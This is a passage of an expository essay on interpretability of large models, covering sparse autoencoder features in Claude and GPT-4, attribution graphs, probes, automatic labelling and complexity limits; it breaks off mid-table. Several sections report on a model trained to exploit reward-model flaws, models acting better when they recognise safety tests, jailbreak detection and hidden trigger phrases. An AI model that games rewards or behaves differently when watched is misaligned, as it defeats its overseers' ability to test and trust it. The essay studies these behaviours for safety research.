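Suppose a user has a 2% chance of considering an obscure film and a 60% chance of liking it if she does. For a popular film, the figures are 40% and 3%. She has a 1.2% chance of watching each film, but the obscure one is a much better recommendation. An engineer can understand this distinction and decide how much weight to give popularity.

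The variable for whether a user considered a film has a copy for each pair of user and film, or about a trillion copies at the scale of Xbox. Viewing records show only which films people watched, so the data alone can't separate a film that a user never considered from one she considered and rejected. Paquet and Koenigstein acknowledge that the answer depends strongly on prior beliefs. For each user, their program randomly draws as many unwatched films as she has watched, generally with higher chances for popular films, and treats them as films she considered and rejected. So although the variable's meaning is clear, its value for a particular user and film is little better than a guess.

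### Kinds and their grounding

A comparison of these models shows how little the number of latent variables alone predicts about readability.

| Model | Latent variables | Kinds to learn | What ties a variable to its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMR-DT | About 600 | About 600 | Medical definitions of diseases |
| Internet diagnosis | 18,848 | One fault rate, for 18,848 named things | Log entries for each request |
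| Google's text model | About 1.3 million per session | About 1.3 million | Only the words and clusters it links to |
| TrueSkill | One per player | One | The rule that connects skill to winning |
| Xbox users' vectors | 124 million | 20 | Nothing for a single coordinate |

TrueSkill is easier to understand than QMR-DT, even with a thousand times as many latent variables, because a reader has to learn only one kind of variable. Having few kinds doesn't guarantee that a model is easy to understand, though. The Xbox vectors have just 20 kinds, but their coordinates are harder to interpret than the 18,848 faults, whose names come from server logs. Google's network has over a million kinds, and nobody fixed their meanings beforehand, but its clusters are still easier to interpret than the Xbox coordinates because each one links directly to words. Wentworth's objection is therefore much stronger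 against the Xbox vectors than against TrueSkill, although both are Bayesian models with explicit priors and millions of unobserved variables.

How a model connects its variables also affects how easy it is to understand. In a model of players' skill, every rating has the same definition, so a player needs to learn only one to understand what hers means. But she may still be unable to trace how it arose, because it depends on her opponents' ratings, which depend on their earlier opponents' ratings, and so on through millions of matches.

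Designers can sometimes give learned variables a firmer meaning without defining every case. *Transparent User Models for Personalization* (2012), another paper in Herbrich's *Publications*, describes a Bayesian model that gives Twitter users "badges" such as "vegetarian" or "Apple fanboy". Each badge starts from a strict rule, for instance that the user's profile contains the phrase "Apple fanboy". The rule misses most people who deserve the badge but seldom selects anyone who doesn't. The model then extends the badge to other users who behave similarly. The badge's name is therefore based on people who described themselves in those words, but someone still has to check whether it fits the users the model adds.

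*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (2026) supports the view that familiar concepts can matter more than technical simplicity. In its experiment, 1,250 people tried to predict how 25 algorithms would rank posts in a social media feed. They predicted even algorithms based on large language models well if the concept behind the algorithm came readily to mind, formed a single idea, and their understanding of it matched the way the algorithm used it. When any of these conditions failed, they had trouble even with an algorithm that only counted words. A single cluster in Google's network, such as the one for jobs, might meet all three conditions, but the combined effect of a million clusters would be much less likely to form a single idea.

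## What has been learned from millions of features in language models

The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are harder to name than the clusters in Google's network because they don't link directly to words. In 2024, two companies tried to interpret dictionaries far larger than Google's network of 1.3 million clusters.

### Two dictionaries from 2024

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized language model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4. Some features in each dictionary were dead, meaning they stayed at zero throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

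| Model | Features | Dead | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The GPT-4 dictionary was half the size of the largest one for Claude but had more working features. Gao and colleagues credit two changes to training. They started the encoder from the same directions as the dictionary, and they trained dead features to explain what the live ones missed. Without such measures, up to 90% of their features died. The count of dead features may include a few that work but are very rarely needed. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, a perfect detector for it has a 99% chance of staying at zero for all 10 million tokens.

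On average, fewer than 300 of Claude's features were active on any one token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The percentage doesn't show how much the remaining variance affects the model's predictions. To test this in GPT-4, Gao and colleagues replaced its activations with reconstructions from its features and measured how well it still predicted text.

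How much of GPT-4's performance the dictionary preserves depends heavily on the measure. A common score compares the damage from replacing a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction to the damage from setting them all to zero. On this score, the dictionary kept 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But zeroing a whole layer ruins a model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. For example, if a model's average prediction error is 2 and zeroing the layer raises it to 12, a reconstruction that raises it to 2.18 scores 98.2%. Gao and colleagues preferred to ask how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in that single layer. They found it would take 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

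### Do the names fit the features?

Templeton and colleagues wanted to establish that a feature's concept is present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the output in a matching way. To test the first claim, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations per feature on a scale from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text).

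One tested feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Texts that activated it strongly were nearly all about the bridge. It was also the most active feature on a sentence about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. It responded to photographs of the bridge too, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Texts that activated the feature weakly got lower ratings, because they were often about other landmarks or related subjects.

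*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the bridge is irrelevant in most cases where the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, and that the strong examples that gave the feature its name may be a small minority. Templeton and colleagues answer that the strongest activations have the most influence on what the model does. That is a good reason to keep the name, but weak activation in a particular text still doesn't show that the model is representing the bridge.

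A description can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" did well on an automatic test because it covers every case where the feature is active. But it also covers "bus stop", where the feature should be inactive, and a test that uses mainly active cases will miss this error. Gao and colleagues tried describing features with short patterns of words instead. For one feature, 97% of the pattern's matches were correct, but the pattern found only 56% of the activations. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%.

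The bridge feature is also weak evidence about typical features, because Templeton and colleagues chose it for its simple interpretation. They therefore compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and the features were considerably easier to interpret on average. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives no single figure for the share of features that are interpretable. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes its results to show that just under half of the features seem interpretable, but adds that this figure is hard to assess because Claude did the interpreting. Gao and colleagues concede that many randomly chosen activations of their features, especially in GPT-4, don't yet fit a single meaning.

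### Turning features up and down

To test a feature's influence, researchers hold it at a chosen value and read what the model writes. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

The researchers tested a feature for errors in computer code more carefully. It became active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python and two other programming languages. It also responded to division by zero but ignored the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not just detecting misspellings. When the researchers set the feature to three times its maximum, Claude reported an error in a program that had none. When they set it to minus five times its maximum, Claude gave the result that a faulty program would have produced without the fault.

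Another feature responds to functions that add numbers. Templeton and colleagues showed Claude a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for its output on 1 and 2. Claude normally answered 2. When they set the addition feature to five times its maximum, Claude answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum.

Such values are far outside the normal range, so these experiments show what a feature can do to the output, which may not be what it usually does. The addition feature was also studied in ordinary use, and it was among the ten features that contributed most to the answer when Claude worked through code that actually added numbers.

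Features can also reveal something that the model's reply leaves out. When a user told Claude to forget a word, Claude said it had, although a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its input. Just before the reply, a feature for inner conflict was active. When Templeton and colleagues held this feature at twice its maximum, Claude repeated the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. They had not been looking for a feature about conflict. They also found features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warned that a model can have a feature for lying without ever lying.

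### What the dictionaries missed

All these experiments concern features that someone picked out. To estimate how much of Claude's knowledge the dictionaries covered, Templeton and colleagues checked whole families of concepts for matching features. Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

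Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the data. A dictionary with N working features had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared once in every N tokens. The largest dictionary, with 12 million working features, would probably miss a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A dictionary would need about a billion working features to have an even chance of including it. A combination of features may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

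Larger dictionaries also divided concepts more finely. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. This makes it hard to tell how many features a complete dictionary would contain. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate, but thought the total was probably orders of magnitude more than they had found, even for the one layer they studied. With their methods, finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training Claude.

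### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, with 30 million features across its layers. The first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised that "Austin" often follows such a sentence about Dallas.

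The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that leads the model to name a capital, whichever state the question is about. This group and the Texas features then activate features that favour the word "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to the Austin features, which looks like the memorised shortcut.

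Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped the features before testing the graph on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the group for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the group for naming a capital weakened and the Texas features hardly changed. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, Haiku continued with words that aren't capitals.

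Next they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". They also tried places that aren't American states. The features for some of these had to be amplified more before the answer changed, perhaps because they fit the mechanism less well.

Some of the agreement between graph and model is weak evidence, because this way of intervening forces features in earlier layers to change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on the changes in Haiku's answers, which the method doesn't guarantee. The switch to Sacramento is convincing because the method didn't force it. If Haiku had relied only on the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have changed the answer.

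The same method can find steps that can't be inferred from the text. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, and don't know whether Haiku planned the others in a way they couldn't detect.

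### Three prompts in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes. They write that even the successful explanations cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Researchers prune much of a graph before reading it. According to *Circuit Tracing*, around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections between them. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the share of behaviour explained by only 20%. The pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Many of the nodes do something obvious, such as marking that a prompt is about numbers, without helping explain which number the model will choose.

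Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they can also miss some of a word's influence. In an example from *Circuit Tracing*, an 18-layer model correctly completed the abbreviation for "The National Digital Analytics Group" by writing "DAG" after the letter N. In the graph, each of the last three words contributes its first letter, but "National" has almost no influence. The researchers suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting attention.

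A broader test compares the original model with the whole replacement model, in which readable features stand in for the MLPs. In the 18-layer model, the two agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of a varied set of prompts. To leave out easy prompts, the researchers kept only those that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure applies to moderately hard cases and not to all text. The replacement model is still far from being able to take over from the original.

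*Circuit Tracing* also looked for connections between features that hold across all prompts. These were often harder to interpret than the graph for a single prompt, because unrelated features can have sizeable weights between them. The researchers did use such connections to explain how the model adds small numbers. For most of what the model does, they could explain individual answers but had no general rule.

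An experiment with Haiku shows both the promise and the limits of tracing. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to answers that advised calling the emergency number 911 whenever the law came up. After a question about law schools, 42% of the model's continuations mentioned calling 911, and 56% urged the user to vote, which also supposedly raised scores. When the researchers suppressed the features for reward-model flaws, the figures fell to 6% and 0%. These features were active in every user-assistant conversation the team examined, even when no flaw was relevant.

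But the same model had also learned to recommend chocolate in recipes, mostly through connections that bypassed the features for reward-model flaws. Someone monitoring only those features would have missed most of the cause. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a search which finds nothing wrong is only weak evidence that a model is safe, because the method has a good chance of missing a problem.

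### A comparison with simple probes

If features are good units for understanding a network, they should also help with practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by using features to detect harmful requests. They compared the features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations, trained on labelled examples to detect one property.

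The requests included jailbreaks, which are worded to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers trained the detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it might rely on an accidental pattern in the training data. For example, if most of the harmful requests in that data asked the model to play a character in a story, the probe might learn to detect storytelling and miss a harmful request written as a school exercise. A probe that can use only a few readable features, such as one for weapons, should be less likely to make this mistake.

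Ordinary linear probes worked almost perfectly, and probes based on sparse autoencoders did worse on the new jailbreaks. After this result, the team was less confident in its argument that readable features should generalise better, and gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of tasks. It tested conditions in which features ought to help, such as scarce data, mislabelled examples, and categories of very unequal size. Probes based on features sometimes outperformed standard methods on individual data sets, but adding them to a collection of those methods did not consistently improve results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early results from the same project repeatedly favoured sparse autoencoders until the researchers compared them with a stronger standard method.

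Simpler methods have also worked well on other tasks where features seemed to succeed. In an exercise where researchers had to find a model's hidden objective, searching its training data by meaning worked well too. Deleting gendered words did well at removing gender bias from a classifier that reads people's biographies. In some cases, though, features have done better. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that, with few labelled examples, suppressing features was better than standard methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text.

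Defenders of dictionaries reply that a probe can find only what someone has already thought to look for. For example, researchers studying a network that plays the board game Othello first looked for a simple representation of whether each square held a black or a white piece. The network instead represented whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Training a dictionary requires neither assumption. Templeton and colleagues also built probe directions from the same few examples they had used to find features. They couldn't interpret any of those directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. So the probes' success at detecting harmful requests doesn't show that they could replace dictionaries for exploring a model.

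This reply assumes that dictionaries find the network's own concepts, which is hard to check when nobody knows what those concepts are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, avoided this problem by using artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs it tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, which alone is poor evidence that they found the right features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than the artificial ones, and the steering experiments are a different kind of evidence.

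### Full understanding or useful tools

After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, as Neel Nanda and his colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in late 2025. The team now starts from a safety problem and chooses a measurable task that stands in for it. Researchers first try simple methods, such as asking the model questions, training a probe or reading its written reasoning, and develop something more complex only if these fail. The team still sees value in curiosity-driven work, but recommends setting a time limit and checking any discovery on a practical task.

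A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use, which makes the test a less reliable guide to its later behaviour. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that when Anthropic studied this problem in a version of Claude Sonnet, simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of interpretability research "probably dead" and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

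Leo Gao, the first author of the GPT-4 study, disagrees. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from late 2025, he argues that researchers should keep trying to fully understand how networks work. He thinks that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is happening inside a model. He also sees steady progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the network, including in his own team's work on networks trained to have few connections.

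*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the practical approach will gradually displace the other one. Interpretability methods must compete with black-box methods, which take less effort. Research then continues if its methods outperform the black-box ones, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. The essay also criticises newer tools that describe activations in sentences, because a reader can't tell which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may include thoughts the model never had.

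The two sides disagree partly because they have different goals. A company that needs to block harmful requests can use an accurate probe without knowing how the network recognises harm. Someone checking the network for an unfamiliar danger has no labelled examples to train a probe on. Results so far strongly support Nanda's doubts about full understanding, since even the best graphs explain only parts of selected answers. But these results come from a few years of work with methods that are still improving, so they are weaker evidence about what later methods could achieve.

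### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

Later research has found structure that earlier dictionaries didn't show. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for the concepts that a model could report or reason with at a given moment. It borrows the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where the theory is that most of the brain's processing is automatic and a small selection of its contents becomes available for speech and deliberate thought.

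The researchers find these concepts with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures the causal effect of each activation on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score of the word "France" by 2, 1 and 3 in three texts, while a push in another direction changes it by 2, −3 and 1. The averages are 2 and 0, so only the first direction has a consistent link with "France". Averaging identifies the words that an activation tends to make more likely across contexts, even if they don't appear in the model's output for a particular text.

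The team calls the resulting set of representations the J-space. According to Anthropic, one representation there can serve many purposes. Once "France" is active, the model can name the country's capital, currency or continent. The J-space patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations, yet they affect how well the model does on tasks that require such flexible use. A dictionary could therefore explain much of the variance and still leave out a small pattern that matters a great deal.

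When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic describes as its higher-order cognitive functions. This experiment goes further than tracing a single prompt because it tests one part of the model across many kinds of task. It still doesn't explain the whole model, and the lens is designed to find only what the model could put into words.

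Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the findings. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), helped develop the workspace theory and wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They had exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and the paper changed partly in response. Their commentary is therefore well informed, but it is not an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* takes a first step toward replication by reproducing a small example on an open model. It also notes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

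Anthropic acknowledges that the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar. Researchers still need methods such as dictionaries and attribution graphs to explain those abilities.

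## Can people or machines read a model with millions of parts?

Dictionaries and attribution graphs contain far more parts than one person can examine. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million features. At one minute each, one person would need about 567,000 hours, or 283 working years of 2,000 hours. Skipping the dead features would cut this to about 100 years. A company could examine all 34 million features in a year by hiring 283 people.

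But a list of names doesn't show how features work together, which is a larger problem than naming them. Two features may jointly cause something that neither would cause alone, as when an alarm goes off only if two switches are both on. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ pairs among 34 million features, and checking them at one minute each would take one person 4.8 billion working years.

### Cutting down the interactions

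Sparsity helps most with explaining a single text. Fewer than 300 of Claude's features are active on an average token, and 300 features form only 44,850 pairs. Sparsity helps much less with explaining the model as a whole. If the 12 million working features were equally common and independent, any given pair would be active together on one token in 1.6 billion, so a trillion tokens would contain each pair about 600 times. Real features cluster by subject, so many pairs are active together less often than that.

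Hierarchy can reduce the number of pairs to check much further. Suppose that features formed groups of ten, that these groups formed larger groups of ten, and so on, and that the members of a group affected the rest of the model only through the group. A reader would then check 45 pairs in each group. With about 3.8 million groups across all levels, that makes 170 million pairs, or five per feature. Programmers build large simulators roughly this way, which is why they can work on one part at a time. Ordinary training does not force a network to have this structure.

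A large model is easier to understand when one rule covers many interactions. In QMR-DT, the noisy-OR rule determines how any two diseases combine to cause a fever, so a doctor has to learn it only once. QMR-DT's designers chose that rule, whereas anyone studying a trained network has to discover its rules.

### Labels written by a language model

Machines can already do much of the work of labelling a model's parts. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2.

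1. GPT-4 receives texts marked with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description.
2. Given only this description, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some texts.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one unrelated to the real activations scores about 0.

The results were poor at first. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did.

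A description can score high despite errors because strong activations dominate the correlation. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the predictions based on its description are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The description misses one of the two tokens on which the neuron is active, yet it scores 0.97.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) extended the method to sparse autoencoders. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, 40 short texts for each feature. The scoring model answers yes-or-no questions instead of predicting exact activations, which makes scoring much cheaper. In "detection", it judges whether a text activates the feature. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. At the prices Paulo and colleagues reported, a dictionary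 of 34 million features would cost roughly the following.

| Task | Model | Cost per 100,000 features | Cost for 34 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the labels | Llama 70B | $20 | $6,800 |
| Detection | Llama 70B | $588 | $200,000 |
| Fuzzing | Llama 70B | $676 | $230,000 |
| Predicting each activation separately | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $219,100 | $74 million |

Checking a label costs far more than writing it. A smaller project, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), spent $5 on labels for 540 features and $45 on scoring them. At that rate, labeling and scoring 34 million features would cost about $3.1 million, which a large AI company could still afford.

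### How far the labels can be trusted

The labels in the 2024 study scored about as well as labels written by a person. The scores also agreed moderately well with people's ratings of 81 labels, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. Scores for individual labels varied a good deal. On one sentence, a label about female pronouns and nouns had a detection score of 0.95, while one about nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts had 0.68. Guessing scores 0.5 when half the test texts activate the feature.

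Such balanced tests make labels look more precise than they are in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues say that a feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. Suppose a label picks out 90% of the texts that activate a feature and 1% of those that don't. It would score 94.5% on a balanced test. But among a million ordinary texts, of which 100 activate the feature, it would pick out 90 of those and about 10,000 others, so more than 99% of the texts it picked out would not activate the feature.

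Labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be too narrow, because they describe the texts that produce those activations well but miss texts that produce weaker ones. Using the whole range of activations can make labels too broad to mean much. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao, who later led the study of GPT-4's features, with first noticing that labels were too broad.

A label can also correctly describe the texts that activate a feature but miss what the feature does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might prepare the model to write a capital letter next or might count sentences. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model write words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs, so they also scored labels by how well they describe the text a model writes when someone turns a feature up. Features with poor fuzzing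 scores did slightly better on this test, so some features that seem meaningless may be easier to describe by their effect on the output than by their inputs.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the 2023 labels more strictly. It tested whether a neuron was active on all the texts its label describes and no others, and whether the neuron had a causal role in how the model used that concept. Even GPT-4's highest-confidence labels had high error rates and little causal support. Neurons are harder to describe than features, so labels for sparse autoencoder features may do better on these tests.

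Testing labels one at a time also misses some failures. *DECODE* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of two features that activate on different, arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms. The label "mathematical terms" would seem reasonable for either feature, but nobody could use it to tell them apart. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) raises the possibility that automatic labels never capture unusual activations, which are the ones a safety researcher would most want to know about.

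Newer methods try to improve on labels based on sample texts. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe a feature directly from its direction in the dictionary, without collecting any texts. It could also describe features from dictionaries it was not trained on. *SAGE* (2025) uses an AI agent to explain features, but its tests covered 10 random features in each of four layers per model, which is a small sample for judging labels for millions of features.

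### Labelling a Bayesian network

The same method should work on a large Bayesian network, because it needs only a number for each node on each text, such as the node's posterior probability. For Google's text model, a language model could read texts in which a cluster is probably active, describe what they share, and predict whether the cluster is active in other texts. It could also read the words that the cluster links to, which would make the cluster easier to label than a feature in a neural network.

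The tests would be just as necessary. For example, a detection test on ordinary web pages would show that the song-lyrics cluster is active on too many of them. Because of explaining away, a cluster's label would also have to fit the variable's role in the whole network. If the program approximates the posteriors, the label would describe the approximation's output, which may differ from what the cluster means in the model.

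Automatic labelling therefore weakens Wentworth's argument that unnamed variables make both kinds of model unreadable, but it doesn't favour either kind. People can estimate an automatic label's error rate instead of just hoping the label is right.

### Grouping features automatically

Language models can also help interpret interactions. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort the features in a graph into groups based on their descriptions. On questions like the one about Dallas and Austin, it found a group for the unstated middle step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts. They then used the system to annotate 1,000 graphs of completed Wikipedia passages, and another language model to pick out the graphs worth a person's time.

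*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) grouped features by what activates them and what they affect, then generated and scored a description for each group. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it found groups responsible for a jailbreak that produces harmful advice, and changing them steered the model. This is better evidence than the capitals task, where people already knew which middle step to look for. But a description of a group in one graph covers only one output.

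### Questions that are hard even for computers

Faster machines may not be enough, because some questions about a model become extremely hard to answer as it grows. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares kinds of model by how hard such questions are to answer. Its example is a journal that uses a program to accept or reject papers. An author might ask what smallest change would get her paper accepted, what fewest facts about it guarantee its rejection, or what share of papers with certain properties the program accepts.

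Suppose the program gives a paper two points for a good motivation, one for citing the journal and one for being short, and accepts any paper with at least three points. A short paper that cites the journal but has a poor motivation gets two points, so it is rejected. The smallest change that would get it accepted is to improve the motivation. The poor motivation alone guarantees rejection, because the other properties add up to only two points. The program accepts three of the four kinds of paper with a good motivation.

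Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard these questions are to answer for three classes of model with yes-or-no inputs. "Fast" means the time to answer grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | Decision diagrams, including decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee the decision? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
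| What is the smallest set of facts that does? | NP-complete | Fast | Probably harder than NP-complete |
| How many cases does the model accept? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

No one knows a fast method for any of the entries not marked "fast", and most computer scientists think none exists. Neural networks are never easier than decision trees or linear models. Finding the smallest set of facts is hard for decision trees, and counting is hard for linear models, so which of those two is easier depends on the question.

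This measure differs from what people usually mean by "interpretable", as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. A decision tree with a billion branches counts as interpretable if a computer can answer questions about it quickly, even though nobody could read it. The smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision might contain 10,000 facts.

Bayesian networks' decisions can also be hard to explain. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) notes that finding even one minimal set of facts that guarantees a decision is NP-hard if nothing restricts how a model represents its decisions. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) works with a decision diagram that makes the same decisions as the network. Given a suitable diagram, the method in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) can summarise every such set in linear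 time, even if there are exponentially many. But no method can quickly convert every Bayesian network into such a diagram unless exact inference is also easy, so this approach helps only when the diagram stays manageable.

### Finding circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about the inside of a neural network. Their results support the view that naming parts is the smaller problem. Given one set of texts about trees and another without trees, a computer can quickly find every neuron that is active on all the texts in the first set and none in the second, just by running the network on them.

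Finding the smallest circuit is much harder. A circuit is a set of neurons that gives the network's output when every other neuron is switched off. Finding a circuit below a given size is NP-complete for a single input. It is probably harder still for all inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit may require trying every input, and a network that takes 30 yes-or-no values has over a billion possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that several kinds of approximation are hard, and that the problem stays hard when the number of layers is limited.

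A less ambitious search is fast. A program can switch neurons off one at a time until the output changes, then switch the last one back on. The neurons still on form a working circuit. The last one is known to be essential, but many of the others may do nothing. According to Adolfi and colleagues, a popular method for finding circuits works much like this, which could explain why it often gives interesting results but includes unnecessary parts and fails on new inputs.

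These results, like those on Bayesian inference, rule out a method that is fast on every network, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. The proofs use networks built to encode difficult puzzles, and training may produce much more orderly ones. Programs called SAT solvers already handle many large logic puzzles of a kind that is hard in the worst case, and researchers could translate the search for a circuit on one input into such a puzzle. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a related approach in vision models, using network verifiers to find circuits with provable guarantees.

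Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are so orderly, because existing methods often disagree with each other and find circuits that don't match the network's behaviour. That is some evidence against order, but imperfect methods could also fail on an orderly network.

### What "understood" might mean

How much these obstacles matter depends on what people want to know. One standard is that every part has a correct description. Automatic labelling makes it practical to describe every part, but if just 1% of the labels for 34 million features were wrong, 340,000 features would have misleading names.

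Someone might instead want to explain any given output, which involves only the parts of the model that were active at the time. Attribution graphs currently give researchers an explanation they find satisfactory for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

A safety researcher may only need to rule out one dangerous property. She could then need to know much less about the model, because she can ignore any part she can show doesn't affect that property. But her claim has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. A model might behave badly only after a particular ten-word phrase, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word phrases. Neither a complete list of labels nor a million explained outputs would show that none of them triggers the bad behavior.

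### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to get guarantees of this kind for 151 very small transformers. Each one takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is meant to return the largest. The team could test all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could compare the accuracy each proof guaranteed with the true accuracy.

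They first worked out how the transformers do the task. The attention on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in its size, so the largest number gets the most attention, and the transformer copies whatever it attends to. The attention depends on a table with 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, but one of its patterns is about 620 times stronger than the next. Because of this repetition, the single rule "pay more attention to larger numbers" replaces thousands of separate interactions.

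Gross and colleagues used this explanation to shorten the proof. They showed, for example, that if a transformer answers correctly on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also answer correctly on the related inputs with four. The table gives averages over all 151 transformers.

| How the proof works | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
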